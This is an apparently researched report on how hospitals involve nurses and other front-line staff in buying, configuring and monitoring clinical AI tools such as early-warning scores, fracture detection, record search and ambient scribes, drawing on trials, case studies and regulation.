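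The researchers randomised whole units instead of individual patients, because clinicians move around the hospital and could have carried the information from one group to the other. Only staff on the intervention units saw the score. The trial covered 74 units in two US health systems, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and Patient Safety Solutions gives the group sizes as 33,024 hospital stays with the score and 27,869 without.

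| Outcome | Units that saw the score, compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 0.55%, against 0.95% |
| Length of stay | About 4% shorter |
| Risk of sepsis | 7.5% lower |
| Risk of unplanned transfer to intensive care | 24.9% higher |

The intervention units had one fewer death for every 250 admissions. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, a later analysis of the trial's data, gives an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.644 (95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778), which means that patients on the intervention units had about 36% less risk of dying at any given point in their stay. The reduction was larger for patients whose main language wasn't English (hazard ratio 0.419). One possible reason is that these patients find it harder to tell a doctor that something is wrong, so a nurse's concern matters more, but the analysis didn't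 test this.

CONCERN's corrected ratio for length of stay is 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99), as Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*. That is a cut of about six hours from the six-day average stay that the researchers had expected. The original figures implied a cut of roughly a tenth, and Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* announced a cut of more than half a day.

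The rise in transfers to intensive care may be how the tool saved lives, if a red icon persuaded doctors to move patients sooner. More transfers also take up more intensive care beds, and a hospital with none free can't act on the warning in the same way.

This evidence is unusually good by the standards of clinical AI. But the trial compared a tool that nurses had helped design with no visible tool, so it could not isolate the effect of the nurses' help. That would have required a third group of units with a similar score that engineers had built alone.

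Some nurses also advised on CONCERN's design, while all of them supplied its data through their charting. The data may explain most of CONCERN's effect, because they capture nurses' unease, which a model based on vital signs would miss. A company could use the same charting in a model without consulting any nurses. Most nurses on the intervention units presumably had no part in the design sessions and received a finished tool with about 30 minutes of training, much as they would after an ordinary purchase.

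Yin and colleagues pooled randomised trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration outside intensive care and found no clear reduction in deaths. For systems based on predictive models, the odds ratio for death was 1.22, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from 0.61 to 2.31. They left CONCERN out of this calculation because its trial mixed intensive care with other wards. CONCERN, which nurses helped to design, apparently saved lives, while other predictive tools showed no clear benefit, but this comparison doesn't establish that the design process made the difference.

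The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The interval reaches down to 0.61, so the other tools could have worked about as well as CONCERN. Yin and colleagues had very low confidence in all their main comparisons, and they note that the tools differed in how staff received the warning and what they were meant to do about it. In one trial, clinicians moved patients who seemed sicker to the beds where the display was switched on, which made the tool look worse than it was. Yin and colleagues also caution that the trials don't show whether fit with the work matters more than the sophistication of the model, because they didn't randomise fit.

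### The Johns Hopkins sepsis system

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, a sepsis alert system from Johns Hopkins, asked clinicians to confirm each alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports results published in 2022: when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients had an 18.7% lower relative risk of dying in hospital, after adjustment.

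The figure compares patients whose care teams answered an alert promptly with patients whose teams didn't. All of them had triggered an alert, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of installing the system. The review rated the study at serious risk of bias because teams don't respond promptly at random. They may be quicker on well-staffed shifts, or when a patient is clearly infected or obviously very ill.

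Staffing alone could make prompt answers to alerts appear to save lives. Suppose, as an invented example, that a prompt answer has no effect on whether a patient dies. On well-staffed shifts, 1,000 patients trigger an alert, teams answer 800 of the alerts promptly and 10% of the patients die. On short-staffed shifts, another 1,000 patients trigger an alert, teams answer 400 promptly and 14% of the patients die. Of the 1,200 patients whose teams answered promptly, 136 die (11.3%), compared with 104 of the other 800 (13%). Prompt answers appear to cut the death rate by about 13% in relative terms, only because more of them came on well-staffed shifts.

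The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, so the real bias is probably smaller than in the example. The study could instead understate the benefit if teams hurry to the sickest patients, because the prompt group would then contain more people who were likely to die whatever anyone did.

The same review describes a different sepsis model, based on deep learning. Its evaluation compared periods before and after the model was introduced, adjusting for changes in the mix of patients, the season and the longer trend. Deaths fell by 17%. That comparison doesn't depend on which teams were quick, which makes it more believable that a good sepsis alert can save lives. Neither study shows whether an alert that staff had helped to choose would save more.

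### Randomising involvement itself

Researchers did not randomise user involvement in any of these comparisons, so differences in resources could again explain the results. A research team that holds focus groups with nurses is probably also careful about its data. CONCERN's four hospitals belong to two large health systems, and clinicians and researchers linked to them developed the tool. A small hospital that bought CONCERN would get the model and the icons without the enthusiasm of the people who made them.

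A nurse in a design session can ask for a different colour or threshold, or a simpler model, whereas a nurse on a purchasing panel usually sees finished products and may only be able to refuse one or adjust its settings. Involving staff in purchasing therefore probably achieves less than studies of their involvement in development suggest, although a panel can reject a tool that nobody on its design team would want to abandon.

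A direct test would randomly assign hospitals either to choose their AI with front-line staff or to buy it as they normally do. Both groups would need the same money, training and technical support, because otherwise any benefit might come from the extra attention.

Deaths would make a poor main outcome for such a trial, because changing how a hospital chooses a tool is likely to have a much smaller effect than the tool itself. Suppose 0.55% of patients die with a tool like CONCERN, and involving staff in the choice would lower this to 0.47%, a further gain one-fifth the size of CONCERN's. A trial would need about 124,000 admissions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is roughly four times as many in total as CONCERN had, and the true requirement would be higher because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar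 outcomes.

Researchers could use measures that are quicker and cheaper to collect than deaths, such as the number of false alerts per shift, the time staff take to answer correct alerts, and the extra work the tool creates. These are possible causes of harm, so a difference in them would be weaker evidence than a difference in deaths. But if hospitals that involved their staff did no better on any of them, it would be hard to believe that involvement had made patients safer.

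A hospital group could run part of this experiment during an ordinary rollout. A group installing one alert at 40 sites could randomly choose 20 where ward nurses would set the threshold, decide who receives the alert and choose how often it repeats. This would test the value of letting staff configure a tool that others had bought. Testing the value of letting staff choose the product would be harder, because the group would have to let its hospitals buy different ones and give up the single contract that made the deal attractive.

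## Hospitals that involve staff in the choice

Some hospitals already let front-line staff help choose equipment and software, without waiting for a trial to show that this makes patients safer. Their methods range from a two-hour test of rival products to a clause in a union contract. The best-measured method comes from the purchase of non-AI equipment.

### Testing products before the purchase

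Before buying 500 infusion pumps, a hospital in Ontario ran usability tests, in which people who would use a product carry out realistic tasks with it while observers count their mistakes. *Human factors engineering* (Ginsburg, 2005) reports that 14 nurses and three anaesthetists from five clinical areas tried pumps from three manufacturers. According to *A review of human factors and infusion pumps*, they had ten minutes of training and then did six tasks, such as setting up a drug from the pump's built-in library. Observers counted errors, critical errors and critical errors that the user failed to notice. Separately, a specialist checked the pumps against 33 design criteria. The two methods gave reasonably similar results, and one pump did clearly better than the others.

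The usual objection is that clinicians can't spare the time. Sessions in Ontario lasted about 40 minutes, so the 17 participants gave a little over 11 hours in total, or less than two minutes for each pump the hospital was buying. A Hong Kong test with 60 nurses and 75-minute sessions took about 75 hours of nurses' time. These figures leave out the time of the specialists who wrote the tasks and ran the sessions. Purchases that include a test can also be slow, and one in Toronto took more than three years.

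Few such tests have been published. The review's search found 233 articles, of which only five, published between 2005 and 2019, described a test that informed the choice of an infusion pump. Hospitals may be more willing to publish a test that went smoothly, so these five probably make the method look better than it is.

In one of the five, a Toronto test of pumps that let patients control their own pain relief, the hospital used the results to decide which pump to buy. The Hong Kong results were less clear-cut, because the best pump depended on whether the researchers looked at speed, mistakes, requests for help or the nurses' opinions. Somebody has to decide beforehand which of these matters most, and that is a good question to ask the staff.

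The easiest thing to collect from staff is their opinion. After staff had trouble securing a patient's airway, a children's hospital in Seattle asked clinicians to compare two brands of laryngoscope, the instrument that gives a view of the windpipe when a patient needs a breathing tube. *Simulation to Assist in the Selection Process of New Airway Equipment* (Roberts, Sawyer and colleagues, 2015) describes how 34 people tried both on manikins, with the brand names hidden. Of their 87 ratings, 77 favoured the same brand, and the hospital used the result to decide what to buy.

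The Seattle staff had real influence, but only over a shortlist of two that the purchasing team had drawn up. The room was open only in business hours, so night staff couldn't take part. Nobody counted errors. There is good reason not to rely on a vote alone, because people may prefer the device they use less well. Cafazzo and colleagues, who run usability tests in Toronto, warn of this "paradox of preference versus performance".

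A teaching hospital in Lille, France, tried a more ambitious version in 2020, when it was replacing its EHR. For *Active Involvement of End-Users in an EHR Procurement Process* (2023), Marcilly, Lesselroth and colleagues recruited three doctors, three nurses, a pharmacist, a medical clerk and an admissions officer. The nine worked through simulated cases on each of the three remaining systems after the vendors had left the room. They wrote down every problem they found and rated how serious it was.

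The staff found 258 of the 265 problems on the final list, and the supervising usability experts found the other seven. Thirty-two of the problems the staff found needed clinical knowledge to spot. In one case the software let nurses prescribe, which their job doesn't allow. In another, a doctor entered the same treatment order twice and got no warning. The hospital used the results to decide which systems should go on to the technical and financial comparison.

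The list of 258 problems is probably incomplete, because it includes only what someone in the room noticed. Where several people from one profession tested a system, about 60% of the problems were found by only one person, so a fourth nurse would probably have found more. The vendors were also badly prepared. Features didn't work, test records locked, and the groups of doctors and nurses completed only 46% to 84% of their tasks. One vendor had already pulled out because it was worried about its product's usability, which suggests that the prospect of a test can weed out weak products.

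The nine staff members were unpaid volunteers. Their three workshops of three hours each took about 81 hours of staff time, plus training. Relying on volunteers keeps the budget small but favours people who have free time or a particular interest in software. A hospital that wants a tired, sceptical night nurse on the panel will probably have to pay for her hours.

Hospitals could also share the cost. Nyarko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, set up four pumps at a US conference for critical-care nurses and paid each participant $100. Every nurse had to be working in adult critical care and to have at least two years' experience with such pumps, which rules out representatives who left the bedside long ago. Each did three tasks on every pump, with five minutes per task. Such a test needn't take anybody off a ward, but it also removes the interruptions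 that make pumps hard to use there. (One of the researchers has received a pump, travel support and payment from the maker of one of the four.)

Among more than 30,000 pumps of four makes in US veterans' hospitals, staff made five times as many errors with one make as with the other three, according to the infusion-pump review. This strongly suggests that buying the right product prevents mistakes. It doesn't show that a usability test would have identified the right one, because the review reports errors during the tests but no error rates from the wards after the purchase.

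Testing a product also differs from deciding whether to buy it. *Human Factors in Procurement*, by Cassano-Piché, Chagpar and colleagues, describes a procedure that a Toronto hospital network developed. A multidisciplinary team agrees what the product must do, and suppliers set up their products with the hospital's own drugs and protocols. A specialist trains the testers so that the vendor can't steer them. But the procedure doesn't settle how much more to pay for a safer product, and if clinicians are involved only as testers, they have no say in that decision.

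Hospitals could use the same method for AI, with one change. Observers can check on a pump's screen whether a task was done correctly, but an AI tool may work smoothly and still give the wrong answer. A fair test therefore has to include some wrong outputs and record whether staff notice them. The experiment with flawed chatbot advice in Pakistan shows how a hospital could do this. Such a test would measure over-reliance before the purchase, but not how often the tool is wrong on the hospital's own patients.

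### Fracture detection at Vestre Viken

Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust that serves about 500,000 people, was the first in the country to buy commercial AI on a large scale. It chose BoneView, which looks for fractures on X-rays. In *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care*, Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues (2026) followed the project from 2021 to 2024 through 65 interviews, a focus group, and observations of meetings and radiographers at work.

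| Phase | Radiologists | Radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Buying, 2020–2022 | A few helped to find uses for AI and met the vendors | No part in the choice |
| Preparing, 2022–2023 | Tested BoneView on local X-rays and helped to map the workflow | Not consulted before the tool went live |
| Using, from August 2023 | Check every image the next day | Run the tool and send most patients with negative results home |

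So most of the people with a say were not the main users. The trust held workshops at each hospital for the groups involved in fracture care, but these were meant to prepare staff for new routines and took place after the trust had chosen the product. During the buying phase, the researchers interviewed 11 leaders, three radiologists and five others. They did not interview many radiographers until the tool was in use, when they spoke to 11.

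Even among the radiologists, some felt well informed and others felt left out, because the process was long and few could spare the time. Involvement can be token even when the hospital acts in good faith. Three radiologists can speak for their colleagues about image quality, but they don't know what it is like to position a frightened child for an X-ray and then wait for the software.

BoneView took between one and five minutes to return a result, and the wait turned out to matter. A radiographer may handle up to 60 X-rays in a shift, and at two to five minutes each that adds up to two to five hours of waiting, though some of it will overlap with other work. A radiographer at the vendor meetings might well have asked about the delay. Some radiographers also objected that the tool meant more time per patient and more responsibility, without extra training or pay.

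Radiologists' and radiographers' trust in BoneView changed in different ways. Before the launch, the radiologists didn't trust it. It had the CE mark, which allows medical devices to be sold in Europe, but they thought the evidence on its quality was thin, and nobody had tested it on their own patients. The hospital trust then ran it on 1,600 past images from the first hospital, and later on about 300 at the others. BoneView performed roughly as well as the vendor had promised and nearly as well as the radiologists, and it found some fractures they had missed. After that, the radiologists became more open to AI, including more advanced tools. The radiographers were more optimistic from the start, and many liked their larger role, but it also brought stress.

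The local test is a good reply to the objection that clinicians are poor judges of a model's accuracy. The objection is fair, as some members of the NHS selection panels said themselves, but the Norwegian radiologists asked for a test on local images and could judge the model by the results.

The study has no comparison hospital, so it can't show that involving radiologists led to a better purchase than managers would have made alone. The researchers also influenced the project by sharing their findings as they went along, and their early interviews helped persuade the trust to run the local test. If BoneView misses a fracture, a radiologist should find it the next day and the hospital can call the patient back. Staff might be much slower to trust a tool without that check.

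In the first six months, 1,500 patients went straight home instead of waiting for a radiologist. The emergency department and the patients gained most, while the imaging department paid for the software. Involving staff in the choice doesn't remove this kind of conflict, but it can reveal it before the hospital signs a contract.

Vestre Viken bought a platform that gives access to several AI products, so that it can try or replace tools without another complicated tender. This could make it easier to drop a bad tool, but radiographers who had no part in the first purchase may have no later one to take part in.

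### Clinicians who write the tasks

Staff can also shape some tools after the hospital has them. At Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, an in-house team built Scout, which uses the kind of AI behind chatbots to answer questions about a patient's record and links each statement to its source. Users type what they want, such as a summary of the current admission, and can save good instructions for reuse. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over 11 months. Its authors all work for the institute that developed Scout.

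Users had saved 752 of these instructions and run them 15,322 times, or 19% of all tasks. Duke asks for more evidence as an instruction is shared more widely. A clinician can use a private one freely but must check the output each time. Before sharing it with up to about five people, the team must test it on at least five patients, and it must score above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance. For up to 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs. Only two instructions had passed the final stage, which makes them available to everyone who might need them.

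These levels of checking are sensible because the amount of checking grows with the number of patients an error could reach. The lower levels are weak, though. An instruction that fails for one patient in ten has a 59% chance of getting through five patients without a failure (0.9⁵), and about a 4% chance of getting through 30 runs. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

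The best argument for the arrangement is an error that clinicians caught in April 2026, before any faulty summary reached a patient's record. While testing an instruction for writing discharge summaries, they found that the model sometimes misread doses described in ordinary prose and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only someone who knew how doctors write such notes could see the mistake. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, and later extended this rule to all users.

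That is one caught error, and it doesn't show how many others clinicians missed. Yeh and colleagues didn't measure clinical outcomes. A separate randomised trial had found that Scout cut the time for record-search tasks by 37.6%, but the trial compared working with and without the tool, so it can't show how much clinicians' authorship contributed.

Nurses again had a smaller part, making up 23 of the 213 people in the first phase of the limited launch. When Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts in July 2026, it included doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some others, but not registered nurses. The 148 registered nurses who already had access ran an average of 36 tasks each, compared with 28 for senior doctors. This suggests that nurses had a use for the tool, but these nurses were volunteers and probably keener than most, so the figure doesn't predict how others would use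 it.

### Programmes and seats

Large US hospital groups also describe standing arrangements for hearing from staff. Diaz reported in October 2026 that workers at Kaiser Permanente, HCA and the Mayo Clinic shape AI investments and the design of tools. It is less clear how many workers are involved, or whether they have ever stopped a purchase. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente and HCA publicly complained about AI the same year. Organisations of that size can consult some staff while others object, so the existence of a programme is poor evidence that most staff have a say.

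Other hospitals use shared governance, in which staff councils help leaders make decisions. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, which includes the American Nurses Association, thinks these hospitals find it easier to involve nurses in AI. In Southwick (2026), *Nurses need a seat at the table in using AI*, he recommends an advisory team of nurses and says that keeping nurses at the centre of procurement makes a hospital more likely to pick the right product. This is an informed opinion, but it isn't based on a comparison of hospitals. His organisation has received a share of $5 million from Google and the Johnson & Johnson Foundation to teach nurses about AI.

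Goettl is more specific about who should be on the team. He told Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that a hospital redesigning emergency triage needs a nurse who works in triage as well as one who specialises in clinical software. The specialist knows how an alert travels through the EHR, and the triage nurse knows what work it interrupts. Including the triage nurse answers the complaint that nurses' representatives haven't worked a shift for years, at least for a while. If she spends two years on committees, she will gradually become that kind of representative herself, so the hospital should replace her from time to time or keep her working shifts.

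Counting the staff on a purchasing panel is easier than measuring their influence. A hospital could record what staff asked for, what changed as a result and why it turned down the rest. This would cost very little, and after a few purchases the records would show whether the nurse on the panel had influenced any of them.

### Contracts and legal rights

All of these arrangements depend on managers' goodwill. A union contract or the law can give staff a firmer say, although that doesn't guarantee a good decision.

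Nurses at several New York hospitals began a 41-day strike in January 2026 and won a three-year contract with safeguards against AI. The first public test of those safeguards came within months. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses who reviewed patients' records to show insurers that care was medically necessary. The union says that software from Datavant replaced them and that this broke the contract. Montefiore calls the union's claims inaccurate and misleading, and describes the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork.

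One of the nurses said that their workflow had changed without explanation when they returned from the strike, and that the redundancy notices came about three months later. If that is right, the contract didn't even secure an early conversation. Whether it failed as a safeguard is less clear, because that depends on how the clause defines AI and whose jobs it covers. These nurses didn't work at the bedside, so a clause about clinical judgement might not protect them. But a clause, unlike a seat on an advisory team, gives the union something to enforce.

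California provides even less evidence of how well such clauses work in practice. Contract talks for Kaiser Permanente's nurses were only starting in July 2026, so any AI clause the talks produce will be too new to judge.

The Montefiore dispute also shows why managers worry that staff will use a purchasing panel to defend their jobs. Staff sometimes will, and with good reason. National Nurses United would rather hospitals hired more nurses than bought tools to get more work from the ones they have, according to Tech Policy Press, although it doesn't rule out AI that helps its members. Its position reflects more than self-interest, since workarounds in the Dutch barcode study were far more common where each nurse had more patients.

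Still, a nurse who expects a tool to eliminate her colleagues' jobs may rate it poorly even if it is accurate. The usability tests suggest that hospitals can address this by having staff perform tasks and counting errors instead of votes. It is hard to fake a pattern of errors across three products without anyone noticing. The hospital can negotiate about jobs separately, before the tests, and give a written promise about redundancies if it can honestly do so. If it can't, the staff's suspicion is justified, and changing the panel's design won't remove it.

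Several European countries give employees rights through works councils, which are elected bodies that represent the staff of a workplace. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act requires employers to inform and consult the council when they plan to use AI in work procedures. They also need its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Public and church-run hospitals have similar bodies under separate rules. (The transnational bodies officially called European Works Councils deal with companies that operate in several countries, so they matter little to an ordinary hospital trust.)

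A German council's power to refuse is strong, but it applies more to software that monitors staff than to software that is inaccurate. A council could hold up a sepsis alert because the software logs how quickly each nurse responds. If three-quarters of the alerts were false, the council could raise this in consultation but would have a much weaker basis for blocking the purchase. Council members may also be porters or accountants who would never receive the alert, so a council can complement a test by ward nurses but can't replace it.

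The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including this duty, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as managing staff, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

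The wording may also leave out many front-line users. Employers must tell workers that they will be "subject to" the system. That clearly covers a nurse whose shifts an AI allocates, but it less obviously covers a radiographer who uses AI to look for fractures, because the software assesses the patient.

In EU employment law, consultation means an exchange of views, whereas an employer can inform staff without listening to them. Where national law requires only that staff be informed, a hospital could sign the contract, set the thresholds, train the super users and then meet its duty by sending staff a notice shortly before the launch.

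## Monitoring after deployment

A hospital that bought a tool without asking its nurses can still learn after deployment what concerns they would have raised. If it fixes or drops the tool, leaving them out of the purchase may have done little lasting harm. That depends on which faults show up in use, who notices them and whether anyone has the power to act on them.

### What a hospital can check

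A model can get worse even if nobody changes it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* explains that patients, clinical practice, equipment and coding systems all change, so the model may no longer suit the data it receives. Researchers call this drift, and it is one of several things a hospital can monitor.

| What to check | Example of a failure | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
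| Accuracy | A sepsis model misses more cases than it did in testing | An analyst who compares alerts with later diagnoses |
| Differences between patient groups | A fracture tool misses more breaks in children | An analyst who splits the results by age, or a children's radiologist |
| Drift | The laboratory changes a blood test and the scores jump | The nurse who suddenly gets twice as many alerts |
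| Overrides | Doctors start dismissing nearly every warning of one type | IT staff who read the logs |
| Time spent | Correcting a drafted note takes longer than writing one | The clinician who corrects it |
| Incidents | A summary contains another patient's details | The clinician who reads it, or the patient |

Users notice a flood of alerts within a shift, but they can't easily notice that a model has begun to miss patients, because a missed patient triggers no alert. Somebody has to compare the alerts with the diagnoses, and that can take months. Suppose a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a month and its model normally catches 60% of them. If the true rate fell to 50%, the model would catch about 25 a month instead of 30, which is within normal monthly variation. The hospital would need about 190 cases, or nearly four months of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual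 5% significance level. To detect the same fall in a group that accounts for a tenth of the cases, it would need more than three years of data.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse for one patient group or one generation of equipment. A clinician who sees those patients every day may suspect a problem long before the data are conclusive.

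A useful alert can also look like a false one. If a fall alert brings a nurse to the bedside in time to prevent a fall, a hospital that judges alerts by later falls will count the alert as a false alarm, and only someone who was in the room can correct that.

### How many hospitals monitor their tools

The American Hospital Association's survey asked about monitoring for the first time in 2024. Chang and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI did some evaluation or monitoring after implementation. The figure was 58% for hospitals that did so for all or most of their models, so about a fifth covered only some or a few. Another 18% answered "don't know", which leaves only about 3% who said they did none. (Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, give 58.1% as the share that monitored, which matches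 the figure for all or most models.)

The "don't know" group is worrying because if the chief information officer, who typically filled in the survey, doesn't know whether anyone checks the models, a ward nurse is unlikely to know where to report a fault. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Part of this steep rise may come from how people filled in the survey, but a hospital can't complain to a developer it can't identify.

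The 79% figure is also generous because it combines evaluation with monitoring, so a single check a month after launch would count. It doesn't show whether ward staff took part in the check or whether the hospital changed anything as a result.

The 2024 monitoring rates are the best available, but they don't cover ambient scribes. More recent figures should exist, because the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) included separate questions on monitoring predictive and generative AI, and on whether end users can see information about how a tool was developed and tested. However, Richwine and colleagues, who analysed the 2025 answers, report adoption but not monitoring.

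Evidence from deployment studies looks much worse. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring was absent, but the studies may simply not have described it. This finding is also compatible with the earlier one, because a hospital's analysts can check accuracy every month without speaking to a clinician.

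Money is one reason for limited monitoring. Advisory Board (2025) reported a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market-research firm Black Book, in which the median hospital had set aside 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget for AI governance and safety. The figure was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. Small independent hospitals, which rely most on what the vendor tells them, are therefore probably the least able to check it.

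### A scribe under continuous monitoring

One of the most detailed accounts of monitoring in practice comes from a vendor, the EHR company Canvas Medical. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Hyperscribe tool, which listens to a consultation and turns it into entries in the patient's chart, such as a diagnosis, a prescription or a treatment plan. Canvas combined experiments, comments from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking, and it tested each new version before release.

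For the experiments, 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases, most of them real consultations. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for what a good note should contain. For each case, two clinicians separately read the transcript and several versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and wrote criteria that would distinguish them. Canvas accepted a rubric only if the best note outscored the worst when a language model scored them repeatedly. It then ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on all the cases.

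The median score rose from 84% to 95%. Nearly all the gain came with the fifth version, when Canvas moved to newer underlying models. Three earlier rounds of changes to the prompts and the structure had left the median at 83% to 84%. Shah and colleagues think that better models did more than their own engineering. The experiments could measure an improvement, but monitoring did not cause most of it.

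Comments from clinicians revealed other problems. Canvas received 107 comments between September and December 2025 from practices using Hyperscribe with real patients. The largest group, 42 comments, concerned missing or inadequate chart entries, such as a one-sentence treatment plan. Eight concerned statements that Hyperscribe had attributed to the wrong person. In one case, a patient talked about her father's psychiatric problems and Hyperscribe recorded them as hers. Canvas traced this to vague instructions at one stage of the process, rewrote them to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart. Only two more complaints of this kind followed.

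Another 22 comments concerned the controls and the workflow. One clinician found that a paused recording had to be resumed before it could be stopped. Canvas redesigned the buttons and added a display showing whether the software was recording. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics could not have caught problems of this kind, because they scored the notes and not the experience of making them. Any clinician who had tried the product for ten minutes would probably have noticed such problems.

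Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while praise rose from 14% to 45%. This is encouraging, but the sample averages about 36 comments a month, so a handful could change the percentages a lot. The comments came from early adopters, who are probably more patient than most. A percentage also gives every complaint equal weight, whether it is about an awkward button or a potentially far more dangerous fault. Shah and colleagues' examples of problems that needed longer investigation include one patient's data contaminating another's, with the cause unclear.

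Technical monitoring caught failures that users might never have seen. In the experiments, at least one error occurred in 6.6% of attempts to write a note, and automatic retries raised the completion rate to 99.6%. A completed note can still be inaccurate, though, for example by recording a father's illness as his daughter's.

The study did not measure effects on patients. Canvas paid for it and employed four of its nine authors, and it took place in practices that use Canvas's EHR, not on hospital wards. Still, it shows that feedback from users can lead to specific fixes within weeks. The company receiving the complaints also owned the software, which helped. A hospital that buys a scribe usually has to pass a complaint to the vendor and wait.

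### Incident reports and recalls

When software harms a patient, US reporting rules depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. If it does, hospitals must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer about any death the device may have caused. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, but may choose whether to report a malfunction that injured nobody. The near miss with the dialysis patient in Nevada would not have required a report even if a regulated device had raised the sepsis flag.

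The reports that are filed often contain too little information to be useful. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) had too little information to tell. A nurse who reports that a monitor gave a wrong reading may have no way to know whether the model, the sensor or the network was at fault.

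Recalls give firmer evidence of faults in the product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is a good reason to watch a new tool closely in its first year. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. But manufacturers recall products that malfunction, and a correct alert that reaches the wrong nurse at the wrong time is not a malfunction, so a tool can fit a ward badly for years without a recall.

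Voluntary schemes may pick up some of what these systems miss. Taylor's *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (2026) reports that ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, now accepts reports of AI errors from healthcare providers. The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, recommends that hospitals treat unsafe AI recommendations, or a sharp drop in performance after an update, like any other patient-safety event, and share them confidentially with an independent body so that hospitals can learn from one another. These reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many events go unreported.

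### Certification and the law

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together health systems and technology companies. Their guidance advises hospitals to check riskier tools more often, so a tool that informs treatment needs more frequent checks than one that helps with paperwork. It also advises hospitals to decide during procurement and contracting who will do the monitoring.

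The Joint Commission turned these ideas into a voluntary certificate in 2026. Ken Grubbs, its chief nursing executive, told Healthcare Dive that hospitals need some type of registry of their AI products, a way to track changes to them and continuing monitoring. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the programme doesn't validate individual tools. A certified hospital can therefore still run a poor sepsis model, although it should be more likely to notice the problem.

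The programme also does not prescribe who sits on governance bodies. The Joint Commission considered doing so, but dropped the idea because in a tiny hospital the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler and draw blood. That is sensible for small hospitals, but it also means large ones are not required to include a bedside nurse. The CHAI playbooks that informed the certificate go further. Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who helped to develop them, says in CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) that the group made sure to name nurses among those whom AI governance should represent. Lee wants users involved from the first evaluation through to decisions about whether to keep a tool.

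Much clinical software falls outside FDA oversight. Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA guidance from January 2026 widened the range of such software that the agency does not regulate. For AI that counts as a device, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance, so that the manufacturer can retrain a model without applying again each time. This speeds up improvements, but a tool that a nurse tested before the purchase may be slightly different two years later, which is a strong reason to keep checking it.

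The EU's AI Act puts monitoring duties on "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system in their work. A hospital with a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. If the system may endanger patients, the hospital must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. The Act also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement for authority could matter a great deal on a ward, because a nurse who spots an error but must follow the protocol anyway has no authority. The European Commission's proposed postponement would delay these duties too.

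### What monitoring misses

Some failures leave no trace in a log, as when American nurses scanned copied wristbands in the corridor. Similarly, when a doctor signs a note drafted by AI, the record looks the same whether she read every line or none. Her agreement could mean that the draft was good or that she relied on it too much. An analyst might therefore report a 98% acceptance rate as a success without knowing which was true.

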